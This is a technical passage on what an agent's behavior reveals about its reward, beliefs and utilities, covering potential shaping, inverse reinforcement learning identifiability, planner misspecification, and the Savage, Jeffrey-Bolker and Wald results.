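The best-known change of this kind comes from work on training agents. An agent that gets a reward only at the end of a long task may take a long time to find it, so designers often add small rewards for progress. The agent may then learn to collect these instead of finishing the task. For example, if it gets a bonus for each step toward a door, it may walk back and forth forever.

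In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a kind of bonus that avoids this problem. Choose a function Φ, called the potential, that gives each state a number and is zero at terminal states, where a run ends. Then replace the reward R with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Ng, Harada and Russell proved that this change, called potential shaping, preserves the optimal policies in every MDP. They also proved a converse, which *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates. An added reward that preserves the optimal policies for all transition probabilities and original rewards must have this form, apart from rescaling the reward or adding a constant.

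The proof of the first result uses a telescoping sum. Along a path s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the discounted sum of the added rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᵀ⁻¹[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

The potential of each intermediate state appears twice, with a plus sign when the agent enters the state and a minus sign when it leaves. Both terms have the same discount factor, so they cancel. The returns of two paths with the same start, end and length therefore change by the same amount, and the difference between them stays the same. If both paths end in a terminal state, their lengths can differ, because the potential there is zero. If both go on forever, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero, so the change in return depends only on the starting state.

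Suppose an agent with γ = 0.9 can reach a terminal state by two paths. Path A gives rewards of 1 and then 3, and path B gives rewards of 2 and then 1. Let the potential be 5 at the start, 10 midway along A, −4 midway along B and 0 at the end.

| Path | First reward | Second reward | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 2 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.9 |
| A after shaping | 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 5 = 5 | 3 + 0 − 10 = −7 | 5 − 0.9 × 7 = −1.3 |
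| B after shaping | 2 − 0.9 × 4 − 5 = −6.6 | 1 + 0 + 4 = 5 | −6.6 + 0.9 × 5 = −2.1 |

Both returns fall by 5, the potential of the starting state, and A is still better by 0.8. Almost everything else about the rewards has changed. Path B used to give more reward on the first step and less on the second, and now it is the other way around. Both returns have also gone from positive to negative.

Adding a constant to every reward is a kind of potential shaping if runs never end, because a potential of k in every state adds (γ − 1)k to each step. But if runs can end, a constant may change the agent's behavior. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, notes that constants are harmless only if something controls the length of the runs. For example, suppose γ = 0.9, and one path gives a reward of 2 in a single step while another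 gives 1 in each of two steps. Their returns are 2 and 1.9. Adding 1 to every reward raises the returns to 3 and 3.8, so the longer path becomes better.

Ng, Harada and Russell's result also depends on the planner, because it applies to planners that compare total returns. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) studies a navigation task in which a run ends when the agent reaches the goal or steps into lava. The potential is minus the remaining distance to the goal, as a fraction of the starting distance. Every run that ends in the goal or in lava collects a total shaping reward of 1, so shaping gives the agent no reason to prefer lava. But halfway to the goal, stepping into lava brings an immediate shaping reward of 0.5, while a step toward the goal brings at most 0.12. A greedy planner, which looks only at the next reward, would step into the lava unless the task's own reward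 discouraged it enough.

### Redistributing reward within a step

Potential shaping moves reward from one step to another. Skalse and colleagues define a second change, S′-redistribution, that moves reward between the possible results of a single step. Two rewards R₁ and R₂ differ by S′-redistribution if, for every state s and action a,

E[R₁(s, a, S′)] = E[R₂(s, a, S′)],

where S′ is the next state, drawn from the transition probabilities. Suppose a delivery truck takes a road that is dry or flooded with equal probability. A reward of 4 for a dry road and 0 for a flooded one has the same average as a reward of 2 for either, or of 100 and −96. Rewards for transitions that never happen can take any value at all. If the reward depends only on the state and the action, S′-redistribution changes nothing.

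Theorem 3.1 of Skalse and colleagues concerns the Q-function. For a policy π, Qπ(s, a) is the average return from taking action a in state s and following π from then on, and Vπ(s) is the average return from following π from the start. The theorem is that the Q-function of a known policy determines the reward up to S′-redistribution. To prove it, one rearranges the Bellman equation, which relates the value of an action to the value of the next one:

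E[R(s, a, S′)] = Qπ(s, a) − γE[Qπ(S′, A′)].

Here A′ is the action π takes in the next state. The right-hand side contains only known quantities, so the average immediate reward of every action in every state is an invariant. Everything that follows from these averages, such as the value of every policy in this environment, is also an invariant.

Potential shaping lowers all the Q-values in a state s by the same amount, Φ(s). An agent's choice between actions in that state depends only on the differences between their values, so its policy does not determine Φ(s).

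### Perfect planners

Suppose the planner is perfect and the observer knows that it takes every optimal action with positive probability. Skalse and colleagues call such a policy maximally supportive. Many more changes to the reward are then possible. A reward R₂ differs from R₁ by an optimality-preserving transformation if there is a function Ψ that gives each state a number, such that for all s and a

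E[R₂(s, a, S′) + γΨ(S′)] ≤ Ψ(s),

with equality exactly when a is optimal under R₁. Any such Ψ is the optimal value function for R₂, because it satisfies the Bellman equation for optimal values. We can construct all of these rewards, up to S′-redistribution, with a simple recipe. Choose any value Ψ(s) for each state and any positive cost k(s, a) for each action that is not optimal, set k(s, a) to zero for optimal actions, and let

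R₂(s, a) = Ψ(s) − γE[Ψ(S′)] − k(s, a).

By Theorem 3.2, a maximally supportive optimal policy determines the reward exactly up to these transformations. The invariants are therefore the set of optimal actions in each state and whatever follows from those sets. The recipe allows any value for each state and any positive penalty for each mistake. This freedom does not contradict the converse that Ng, Harada and Russell proved, because their added reward has to preserve optimal policies in every environment, and here it only has to do so in the known one.

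The robot from the example with five explanations shows how much the reward can still vary. It charges when its battery is low and works when the battery is full, and its discount rate is 0.9. All four rewards in the table make this policy optimal. The last two columns give the value the robot loses by making each mistake once and then acting optimally.

| Reward | Low, charge | Low, work | Full, charge | Full, work | Value at low | Value at full | Cost of working when low | Cost of charging when full |
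|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 4.74 | 5.26 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Shaped, with Φ(full) = 10 and Φ(low) = 0 | 9 | 0.2 | −1 | −9 | 4.74 | −4.74 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Shaped, with Φ equal to the original values | 0 | −0.27 | −0.53 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Reward for following the policy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 |

Someone watching a perfect robot knows that both mistakes are bad, but not how bad, or which is worse. With Ψ at zero, for example, rewards of −1 for working on a low battery, −0.1 for charging a full one and 0 otherwise make the first mistake ten times as bad as the second. Swapping the −1 and −0.1 reverses this.

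The assumption that the agent takes every optimal action is strong. If the agent may instead break ties however it likes, an action it never takes might still be optimal. A reward of zero everywhere then fits every policy, because it makes all policies equally good. Ng and Russell pointed this out in 2000, when they introduced the problem of inverse reinforcement learning. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add that, conversely, an agent that cares about nothing may behave in any way, including exactly as if it had a particular goal. Allowing arbitrary tie-breaking also weakens the invariants. The observer can conclude that each action the agent takes is at least as good as the alternatives, but not that it is strictly better than any of them.

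A second assumption is that the agent's probabilities for choosing among optimal actions carry no further information about the reward. Skalse and colleagues note that an agent could in principle encode its entire reward function in the decimal digits of one such probability. An observer who knew the encoding could recover the reward exactly.

### Noisy planners

Noisy planners take every action with some probability but favor the better ones. Two are common in inverse reinforcement learning. The Boltzmann-rational planner chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(β·A\*(s, a)), where A\*(s, a) is the advantage of the action. The maximum causal entropy planner maximizes the expected discounted sum of rewards plus a bonus for randomness. The bonus at each step is 1/β times the entropy of the action probabilities, a measure of how evenly they are spread.

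Skalse and Abate motivate the entropy planner with an example in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024). A traveler can take a direct train or a route with several changes. The route with changes is slightly faster if every connection works and slower if one fails. A traveler who sometimes makes mistakes may choose the direct train, even though a perfect planner would choose the route with changes.

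For the entropy planner, the policy satisfies

log π(a|s) = β(Q(s, a) − V(s)).

Here Q is the "soft" Q-function, which includes the future randomness bonuses, and V(s) = (1/β) log Σ exp(βQ(s, a)), with the sum over all actions. If the observer knows β, dividing log π by β gives the soft advantage Q − V of every action. For the Boltzmann planner, the observer compares each action with the most likely action a\* in the same state:

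A\*(s, a) = (1/β) log[π(a|s) / π(a\*|s)].

Skalse and colleagues prove (Theorem 3.3) that both kinds of policy determine the reward up to potential shaping and S′-redistribution. For the entropy planner, the main step is that a change to the Q-values in a state preserves the action probabilities if and only if it adds the same number to every Q-value. So if R₁ and R₂ give the same policy, their soft Q-functions differ by some B(s) in each state. By the Bellman equation, their expected rewards then differ by B(s) − γE[B(S′)], which is potential shaping with Φ = −B.

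Neither change affects the advantage of any action or the difference in value between any two policies. With β known, a noisy policy therefore has these invariants:

- the advantage of every action in every state, whatever policy the agent follows afterward;
- the difference in value between any two policies from the same distribution of starting states, including policies the agent never uses;
- the complete ranking of policies, from best to worst.

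The average reward for a single step is still undetermined, and so is the value of any nonterminal state. The value lost by each mistake is the same in the first two rows of the robot's table, but a full battery is better than a low one in the first row and much worse in the second. An observer who knows exactly how much value every mistake loses therefore still can't tell which battery state is better for the robot to start in.

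The robot's reward consists of four numbers. Two can vary freely, because each of the two states has one potential, and two combinations of the numbers stay fixed. In general, a reward that depends only on the state and the action consists of |S| × |A| numbers, and without terminal states a noisy policy fixes |S| × (|A| − 1) combinations of them.

Econometricians reached a similar result earlier, which *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces to 2002 work by Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar on dynamic discrete choice, the study of people who make a series of choices over time. For the entropy planner, *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an explicit formula for every reward that fits when the agent has a finite number of steps. Each assignment of soft values to states and times (with zero at the end) corresponds to exactly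 one of these rewards. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) points out an especially simple reward, the logarithm of the policy itself (when β is 1). This reward is higher for actions the agent is already more likely to take, much like the degenerate reward R_π. But with the planner known, it has the same advantages as the true reward, so it ranks all policies correctly.

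*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows the remaining ambiguity in a numerical experiment. The algorithm was given the exact transition probabilities and the exact policy of an entropy planner with a discount rate of 0.95. It found a reward that reproduced the policy closely but clearly differed from the true one. More data would not have helped, because the algorithm already had full information.

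According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the observer can exactly identify a reward that depends on the state and the action if they know some policy whose expected reward is zero in every state. That policy's value is zero everywhere, so an action's advantage relative to it equals the action's reward, and advantages are invariants. For example, if the observer of the noisy robot knows that charging always earns zero reward, only the first row of the table is possible.

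If β is unknown, the observer can't separate the size of the reward from the amount of noise, because doubling every reward and halving β gives the same policy. The ratios between advantages are still invariants. The robot loses about 1.9 times as much by charging a full battery as by working on a low one, whatever β is. The ranking of policies is also an invariant, because two rewards rank all policies the same way exactly when they differ by potential shaping, S′-redistribution and multiplication by a positive number, as Skalse and Abate prove.

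### Why mistakes are informative

An agent that makes mistakes reveals more about its reward than one that never does. A perfect planner's choices depend only on which action is best, but a noisy planner of the kinds above makes mistakes less often when they lose more reward, so we can infer how much reward a mistake loses from how often the planner makes it.

If the robot is Boltzmann-rational with β = 5 and has the original reward, it works on a low battery about 20 percent of the time and charges a full one about 7 percent of the time. With the last reward in the table, it would make each mistake 0.7 percent of the time. An observer who knows β can easily tell these rewards apart, but couldn't if the robot always acted optimally.

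This depends on the form of the noise. If the robot instead chose the best action 90 percent of the time and the other action 10 percent, however much worse that action was, the observer would again learn only which action is best in each state. Similarly, Skalse and colleagues point out that when people compare pairs of behaviors, Boltzmann noise in their answers reveals how much better one behavior is than the other, but many other kinds of noise do not.

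The theorems also assume that the observer knows the exact probability of every action. With β at 50, the robot would work on a low battery about once in 900,000 choices and charge a full battery less than once in a hundred billion. In practice, an observer would learn little more from this robot than from a perfect one.

Noise also helps when the observer has only recordings of runs and not the policy itself. A noisy agent tries every action, so with enough recordings the observer can work out the agent's policy in every state the agent can reach. A perfect agent may never visit some of these states. The rewards there could then take many values, as long as they aren't high enough to make going there the best choice.

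### When the assumed planner is slightly wrong

Nobody knows exactly how a person or a trained system plans. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study what happens when an observer assumes a planner f but the agent uses a planner g. If the true reward is R, the observer sees the policy g(R) and infers some reward R_h with f(R_h) = g(R). They ask how far R_h can be from R.

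To measure this, Skalse and Abate use a distance called STARC. For each reward, they consider all the rewards that differ from it by potential shaping and S′-redistribution, choose the one whose squared entries have the smallest sum, and scale it to length 1. The STARC distance between two rewards is half the ordinary distance between their scaled versions. It is 0 if the rewards rank all policies in the same way and 1 if they rank them in opposite ways. An observer who always reported a reward of zero would be wrong by 0.5, because that is the distance from zero to any reward that distinguishes between policies.

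If the observer has the wrong β for either noisy planner, the inferred reward still ranks all policies correctly. More generally, Skalse and Abate show that assuming a noisy planner f when the true planner is g leads to an error of at most ε in the inferred reward exactly when g produces from each reward the policy that f would produce from some reward within ε of it. A wrong β meets this condition with ε = 0, because changing β has the same effect as rescaling the reward.

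The longer paper by Skalse and Abate has a similar test for an observer who only wants to know which policies are optimal. This test implies that assuming a Boltzmann planner is safe if the agent takes every action with some probability and its most likely actions in each state are exactly the optimal ones. The robot that errs 10 percent of the time meets this condition. An observer who assumed Boltzmann noise with β = 5 would conclude that each mistake lowers the expected return by about 0.44, when the true reductions are 0.27 and 0.53, but would be right about the best action in each state.

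An error in the discount rate is more serious. Potential shaping leaves optimal, Boltzmann-rational and entropy-maximizing policies unchanged. Skalse and Abate prove that for any planner with this property, even a tiny error in the discount rate rules out any guarantee better than 0.5, provided that actions affect what happens next in at least one state.

A small environment that they use shows why. An agent can go directly to the end or make a detour through one other state. Suppose the direct route gives a reward of 0.5, the detour gives nothing, and the agent discounts at 0.89. The observer assumes 0.9 and correctly infers from the agent's choices that the direct route is better by 0.5. But a different reward function also fits at 0.9. It gives 0.5 for the direct route, and 90 and then −100 for the detour, which is worth 90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0. At the agent's real discount rate, this reward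 function makes the detour worth 90 − 0.89 × 100 = 1, so the detour appears better. If the observer's error were smaller, larger rewards would have the same effect.

The error does no harm if the observer keeps using the wrong discount rate. At 0.9, the direct route is optimal under the inferred reward, and the agent does prefer that route. More generally, if a reward fits a Boltzmann policy at the wrong rate, a planner using that reward at the same rate in the same environment still finds the agent's best actions. Problems arise when someone treats the reward as a description of what the agent wants and combines it with the correct rate.

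Errors about the transition probabilities are just as serious. For any planner whose policies stay the same under S′-redistribution, even the smallest error rules out a guarantee better than 0.5. Skalse and Abate give the example of a slippery grid, where an agent that tries to move right goes right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. A reward of 1 for each of these results has the same average as a reward of −1 for going exactly right and 2 for each diagonal. If the observer wrongly believes that the agent always moves exactly as intended, the first reward appears to favor moving right and the second appears to penalize it. (The same ambiguity causes problems when someone uses an inferred reward in a new environment.)

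Small errors in the policy itself can also lead an observer to infer a completely wrong reward. If we divide the robot's original reward by 1,000 and keep β = 5, the robot acts almost at random and works on a full battery 50.07 percent of the time. If we also reverse the sign of the reward, this falls to 49.88 percent. The two rewards rank all policies in opposite orders, but an observer would need hundreds of thousands of choices to tell the robots apart. Skalse and Abate prove that every continuous planner, meaning one that gives similar policies for similar rewards, has this problem. Excluding small rewards doesn't solve it, because adding a large potential makes a small reward large without changing the policy. The observer would have to assume that the agent's mistakes substantially reduce the reward it receives.

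Skalse and Abate conclude that observers should be very cautious about inferring preferences in this way. They point out that estimates of how people discount the future vary widely, so errors in the discount rate are hard to avoid. Their results describe the worst case, however, where a single pair of strange rewards is enough to rule out a guarantee. A reward that gives 90 and then takes away 100 is an unlikely goal for most agents, and an observer who could exclude such rewards might get a much better guarantee. Skalse and Abate also cite a 2021 empirical study by Chan and colleagues, which found that wrong assumptions about the planner can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that these errors shrink as the assumptions improve.

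## What is shared when beliefs and utilities are both unknown

So far the observer has known the transition probabilities and assumed that the agent knows them too. But an agent may have its own beliefs about the environment. An observer who knows neither these beliefs nor the utility may be unable to tell from behavior how each contributes, because a change in beliefs can cancel out a change in utility even when the agent maximizes expected utility perfectly.

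Suppose the person with the umbrella loses 1 unit of utility by carrying it and L units by getting wet, and she thinks the chance of rain is p. The observer then knows that p × L > 1. A chance of 0.8 and a loss of 2 fit, because their product is 1.6, and so do a chance of 0.2 and a loss of 10, whose product is 2. Since p is at most 1, L must be greater than 1. But p could be any positive probability, because a large enough loss makes up for a small chance.

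Observing more choices narrows down the possible pairs of p and L. If the observer offers her heavier umbrellas and finds that she carries one only when the disutility of carrying it is less than 2, then p × L is exactly 2. This excludes the first pair, but a chance of 0.8 with a loss of 2.5 and a chance of 0.2 with a loss of 10 both still fit.

The observer could try to tell these two apart by watching how she reacts to evidence. Suppose a forecast of dry weather comes before 30 percent of rainy days and 90 percent of dry ones. If she had put the chance of rain at 0.8, the forecast lowers it to 0.57, and she still carries the umbrella because 0.57 × 2.5 is about 1.4. If she had put the chance at 0.2, the forecast lowers it to 0.08, and she leaves the umbrella at home because 0.08 × 10 is about 0.8.

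However, this test works only if she minds carrying an umbrella equally in any weather. She might mind it less in the rain, when everyone else has one too. The table compares the person who puts the chance of rain at 0.2 with someone who thinks rain is likely but whose losses depend on the weather.

| | Rain unlikely | Rain likely |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of rain | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Loss from carrying in rain | 1 | 0.25 |
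| Loss from carrying in dry weather | 1 | 4 |
| Loss from getting wet | 10 | 2.5 |
| Expected loss: carry / leave at home | 1 / 2 | 1 / 2 |
| Same, after the forecast | 1 / 0.77 | 1.86 / 1.43 |

Both people carry the umbrella when there is no forecast and leave it at home when the forecast is dry. They would make the same choice as each other whatever evidence they had about the weather and however heavy the umbrella was.

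### What choices determine

The same construction works in general. Let P(s) be the agent's probability for state s, and let u(s, x) be its utility for outcome x in that state. If an option f leads to outcome f(s) in state s, its expected utility is

Σ P(s) · u(s, f(s)).

Any other distribution P′ that gives positive probability to the same states yields the same choices if the utility is replaced with u′(s, x) = u(s, x) · P(s)/P′(s). Then P′(s) · u′(s, x) equals P(s) · u(s, x) for every state, so every option keeps its expected utility. Observations don't help distinguish the two versions, because a Bayesian agent multiplies the term for each state by the probability of the observation in that state, which is the same in both.

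Choices therefore determine at most the products P(s) · u(s, x). Even these can vary a little. The agent chooses in the same way if we multiply all of them by one positive number, or add a constant in some state that the agent gets whatever it does. If the observer sees choices among a rich enough set of options, the invariants are the agent's ranking of outcomes within each state and the relative sizes of the differences

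P(s) · [u(s, x) − u(s, y)]

across states. For both people in the table, avoiding a soaking counts for 1.8 in the rain, and avoiding a useless umbrella counts for 0.8 in dry weather.

The observer learns almost nothing about the agent's probabilities. If the agent's choices show that it cares what happens in some state, it must give that state a positive probability. If they don't, the agent may consider the state impossible, or it may not care what happens there.

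### Savage's uniqueness theorem

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage published a theorem that seems to contradict this. He considered acts, each of which assigns an outcome to every state, and gave axioms for a rational agent's preferences among them. Preferences that satisfy the axioms fit exactly one probability distribution and a utility that is unique up to scale and an added constant.

*Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism* (Broome, 1990) explains how Savage compares an agent's probabilities by offering it a bet. We choose a better prize and a worse one, and ask whether the agent would rather get the better prize if event E happens or if event F happens, with the worse prize otherwise. An agent that prefers to bet on E considers E more likely. Savage's Postulate 4 guarantees that the answer is the same whichever two prizes we use.

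But the method assumes that a prize is worth the same in every state. An ice cream is worth more on a hot day, so someone who would rather win one if tomorrow is hot does not necessarily expect a hot day. *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli, 2019) shows that Savage's axioms allow some dependence of this kind. Suppose an agent is always indifferent between winning a prize if E happens and winning it if E doesn't happen. On Savage's account, the agent gives E a probability of one half. It might instead give E a probability of one third, and value every prize 1.5 times as much if E happens and 0.75 times as much if it doesn't. Its preferences would be the same, because ⅓ × 1.5 and ⅔ × 0.75 both equal one half, so they would satisfy the same axioms.

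The probability distribution is therefore unique only among explanations in which utility does not depend on the state. That assumption is reasonable for an agent that wants only points in a game, but the observer can't confirm it from the agent's choices. To get around this, some economists would ask people what they believe, while others would study situations in which the agent can influence which state occurs.

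### Jeffrey and Bolker

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a theory that makes no distinction between states and outcomes. Agents have preferences among propositions, such as "it will rain tomorrow". The desirability U(A) of a proposition A measures how welcome the news would be that A is true. If A and B can't both be true, the desirability of "A or B" is their average, weighted by their probabilities:

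U(A or B) = [P(A)U(A) + P(B)U(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

The mathematician Ethan Bolker worked out which preferences have this form. They must be complete and continuous and satisfy two further conditions, averaging and impartiality. Averaging means that "A or B" ranks between A and B. Impartiality is about testing whether two equally desirable propositions, A and B, are also equally probable. If we choose a third proposition C that is better or worse than both, we can check whether "A or C" is as desirable as "B or C". Impartiality requires the result to be the same for every such C.

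Bolker also proved how far the preferences determine the probabilities. The formulas are simplest if we set the desirability of a certainty, a proposition true in every possible world, to zero. All the pairs of probability and desirability that fit the same preferences are then given by

P′(A) = P(A) · (1 + cU(A)) and U′(A) = aU(A) / (1 + cU(A)),

where a is any positive number and c is any number that keeps all the probabilities positive. The second formula is a fractional linear transformation. The first makes good news more probable and bad news less probable if c is positive, and the reverse if c is negative.

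For example, suppose an agent cares only about whether tomorrow is sunny, cloudy or rainy. Each column of the table gives a probability and a desirability, with *a* = 1.

| Proposition | c = 0 | c = 0.25 | c = −0.5 | Probability × desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | 0.5, 1 | 0.625, 0.8 | 0.25, 2 | 0.5 |
| Cloud | 0.25, 0 | 0.25, 0 | 0.25, 0 | 0 |
| Rain | 0.25, −2 | 0.125, −4 | 0.5, −1 | −0.5 |
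| Sun or cloud | 0.75, 0.67 | 0.875, 0.57 | 0.5, 1 | 0.5 |
| Cloud or rain | 0.5, −1 | 0.375, −1.33 | 0.75, −0.67 | −0.5 |

The five propositions rank in the same order in all three columns, but sun is more likely than rain in only some of them. As with the umbrella, the product of probability and desirability stays the same, or changes only in scale if a is not 1. Some probabilities are also invariant. News of a cloudy day is exactly as welcome as no news, so its desirability is zero and its probability is always 0.25. More generally, if two propositions are equally desirable, their probabilities change by the same factor, so the ratio between them is invariant.

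The other probabilities are bounded. To keep the probabilities of sun and rain positive, c must be between −1 and 0.5, so the chance of rain can be anywhere between 0 and 0.75. The range is narrower for an agent with more extreme desirabilities. If they extended from −100 to 100, c would have to be between −0.01 and 0.01, and the probability of a proposition with desirability 1 could change by at most 1 percent. If the desirabilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit, c must be zero and the preferences determine every probability exactly. Bolker's *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision* describes the unbounded case as a one-dimensional cone of measures and the bounded case as a two-dimensional one.

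Savage's method determines the probabilities more tightly because it uses more preferences, including preferences about gambles such as "sun if this coin lands heads and rain if it lands tails", which no coin could bring about. Jeffrey considered it an advantage that his theory doesn't need such gambles. But even his theory uses preferences that an observer of behavior would rarely see, since nobody can choose between sun and rain.

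### One hypothesis or many

Now suppose the observer knows the agent's utility but not its beliefs. The observer may still be unable to find out which hypotheses the agent has, as in the example of heaven and hell.

Consider an agent that watches a coin. It thinks the coin has some fixed chance of landing heads and considers every chance from 0 to 1 equally likely. After r heads in n flips, it gives the next flip a probability of (r + 1)/(n + 2) of landing heads. A second agent is certain of a single hypothesis, that the flips follow the draws from a Pólya urn, with red for heads. The urn starts with one red ball and one black one, and each drawn ball goes back with another of the same color. After r red balls in n draws, r + 1 of the n + 2 balls in the urn are red, so the second agent also gives heads a probability of (r + 1)/(n + 2).

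The first agent has infinitely many hypotheses and seems to learn which is true, while the second has one hypothesis and never revises it. But both give the same probability to every sequence of flips, so they would accept exactly the same bets.

Expected utility is linear in probabilities. If an agent gives weight wᵢ to environment i, and a policy π has value Vᵢ(π) there, then the policy's value under the prior is Σ wᵢVᵢ(π). This is also its value in the single environment that first picks i with probability wᵢ and then behaves like environment i. So even when the utility is known, the agent's choices can determine at most its predictive distribution (the probabilities it gives to observations after each history and action), and never the list of hypotheses behind it.

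A stronger assumption about the hypothesis class can make the prior an invariant again. If every hypothesis describes independent flips of a coin with a fixed chance of heads, a theorem by the statistician Bruno de Finetti implies that the predictions for an infinite sequence determine the prior. This requires the whole sequence. For an agent that will see only three flips, a uniform prior gives the same predictions as a prior split evenly between two coins, with a 21.1 percent and a 78.9 percent chance of heads. The predictions first differ at four flips, where the chance of four heads is 20 percent under the uniform prior and 19.4 percent under the two-coin prior.

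### The priors that support one policy

An observer usually sees one policy, not the agent's response to every possible bet. Suppose the observer knows the utility and the list of environments, and wants to find the priors that would make the policy optimal. A simple case has two environments and three policies.

| Policy | Value in environment 1 | Value in environment 2 | Optimal if the prior for environment 2 is |
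|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | at most 0.4 |
| B | 6 | 6 | between 0.4 and 0.6 |
| C | 0 | 10 | at least 0.6 |

An agent that follows B gives the second environment a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, and its behavior doesn't narrow that range further. In general, each alternative policy σ excludes the priors for which Σ wᵢVᵢ(σ) is greater than Σ wᵢVᵢ(π). The remaining priors form a convex set, so any mixture of two priors that support π also supports π.

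If B were worth only 4 in each environment, no prior would support it, because an agent that tossed a fair coin to decide between A and C would expect 5 in both. More generally, with finitely many environments and policies, a policy is optimal for some prior if and only if no randomized policy does strictly better in every environment. This theorem goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald in 1947. Greinecker and Kuzmics (2022) state it in this form, which is due to the economist David Pearce, in *Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty*.

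To see why, we can represent each policy by the list of its values in all the environments. Since agents can randomize, the achievable lists form a convex set. If no policy does better than π everywhere, this set does not overlap with the convex set of lists that exceed π's in every entry. A flat boundary then separates the two sets, and none of the coefficients that define it can be negative. If we rescale these coefficients to add up to 1, they form a prior for which π is optimal.

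### Worst-case agents that look Bayesian

Wald's theorem applies to any agent that avoids such inferior policies, even one that doesn't maximize expected utility. An infra-Bayesian agent, which judges policies by their worst case, may therefore behave exactly like a Bayesian.

Some features of the set of distributions never affect the agent's choices. An agent that considers only the probabilities 0.3 and 0.7 for an event gives every policy the same worst-case value as an agent that considers every probability from 0.3 to 0.7. This is because a policy's expected value under a mixture of two distributions lies between its values under the two. In general, replacing a set of distributions with its closed convex hull, which adds all the mixtures and their limits, leaves every policy's worst-case value unchanged, so requiring infra-Bayesian beliefs to be closed and convex excludes no behavior.

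As with the coin and the urn, the observer also cannot see how the set came about. An agent might give equal weight to two hypotheses, one that puts the event's probability between 0 and 0.4 and another that puts it between 0.6 and 1. The lower ends average 0.3 and the upper ends average 0.7, so the agent bets on this event as if it had a single hypothesis with the range 0.3 to 0.7.

The minimax theorem leads to a stronger equivalence. Let V(π, P) be the expected value of policy π under distribution P, and let C be the agent's set of distributions. The following conditions are sufficient:

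- the agent can randomize among finitely many basic policies;
- C is convex and compact (closed and bounded, in the finite case);
- V(π, P) is linear in the randomization and linear and continuous in P;
- C does not depend on which policy the agent chooses.

Then the best worst-case value equals the lowest value that a Bayesian could expect for any distribution in C:

max over π of min over P of V(π, P) = min over P of max over π of V(π, P).

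Call this number v. Let π\* be the worst-case agent's policy and P\* a distribution that attains the minimum on the right (a least favorable prior). Under P\*, no policy is worth more than v. But π\* is worth at least v under every distribution in C, including P\*, so it is optimal for a Bayesian with prior P\*.

In the table of three policies, an agent that considers every prior possible chooses B, which guarantees 6. So does a Bayesian who gives each environment a probability of one half. *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty* (Kuzmics, 2017) concludes that someone who follows Wald's worst-case rule may have preferences that no single prior fits, but always chooses as if she had a single prior. Reinforcement learning researchers have used this equivalence to choose a prior for a Bayesian agent. *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (Buening et al.) found that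 the policies for worst-case priors are more robust than those for uniform priors.

### When ambiguity aversion is visible

Some choices reveal ambiguity aversion, a preference for known odds over unknown ones. Suppose an agent's utility is linear in money, so it values a bet at its expected payment. It prefers a certain payment of 0.4 to a bet that pays 1 if an event happens, and also to a bet that pays 1 if the event doesn't happen. No single probability for the event fits both preferences, because the first requires a probability below 0.4 and the second requires one above 0.6. A range of probabilities from 0.3 to 0.7 fits both if the agent values each bet at its lowest expected payment over that range, which is 0.3.

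Other ranges also fit. The lower end has to be below 0.4 and the upper end above 0.6, so every range that fits contains all the probabilities from 0.4 to 0.6. To find the ends exactly, the observer could vary the certain payment. If the agent is indifferent between the first bet and 0.3, the lower end is 0.3, and if it is indifferent between the second bet and 0.3, the upper end is 0.7.

The conclusion depends on assumptions about the utility and the planner. A Bayesian whose utility is the square root of the payment would also prefer 0.4 to either bet if she gave the event a probability of one half, since the square root of 0.4 is 0.63 and each bet would be worth only 0.5. Another agent might consider every probability from 0 to 1 possible and give the worst case a weight of 0.7 and the best case a weight of 0.3. If a bet pays x when the event happens and a smaller amount y when it does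 not, both this agent and the worst-case agent with the range 0.3 to 0.7 would value it at 0.3x + 0.7y. They also agree on bets that pay more when the event does not happen. An observer who doesn't know how pessimistic the agent is therefore can't tell how wide a range of probabilities it considers possible.

Randomization can also hide ambiguity aversion. The economist Howard Raiffa pointed out in 1961 that someone who tosses a fair coin to decide which way to bet wins half the time, whatever the event's probability. If the agent could choose between a certain 0.4, the two bets and this coin toss, it would prefer the coin toss, which is worth 0.5 even in the worst case. Ingrid, who refused Omega's bet, would also prefer to toss a coin if Omega couldn't predict the result, because she would be right half the time and gain 5 cents on average.

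Greinecker and Kuzmics show that ambiguity aversion can disappear without a coin. In their example, a trader can buy or sell up to one unit of an asset that will be worth either −1 or 1. She thinks the probability of the higher value is between 0.25 and 0.75. If she knows the price and it is between −0.5 and 0.5, she does not trade, because both buying and selling lose money in the worst case. A Bayesian with linear utility would refuse to trade at one price at most, so the trader's behavior reveals her ambiguity aversion.

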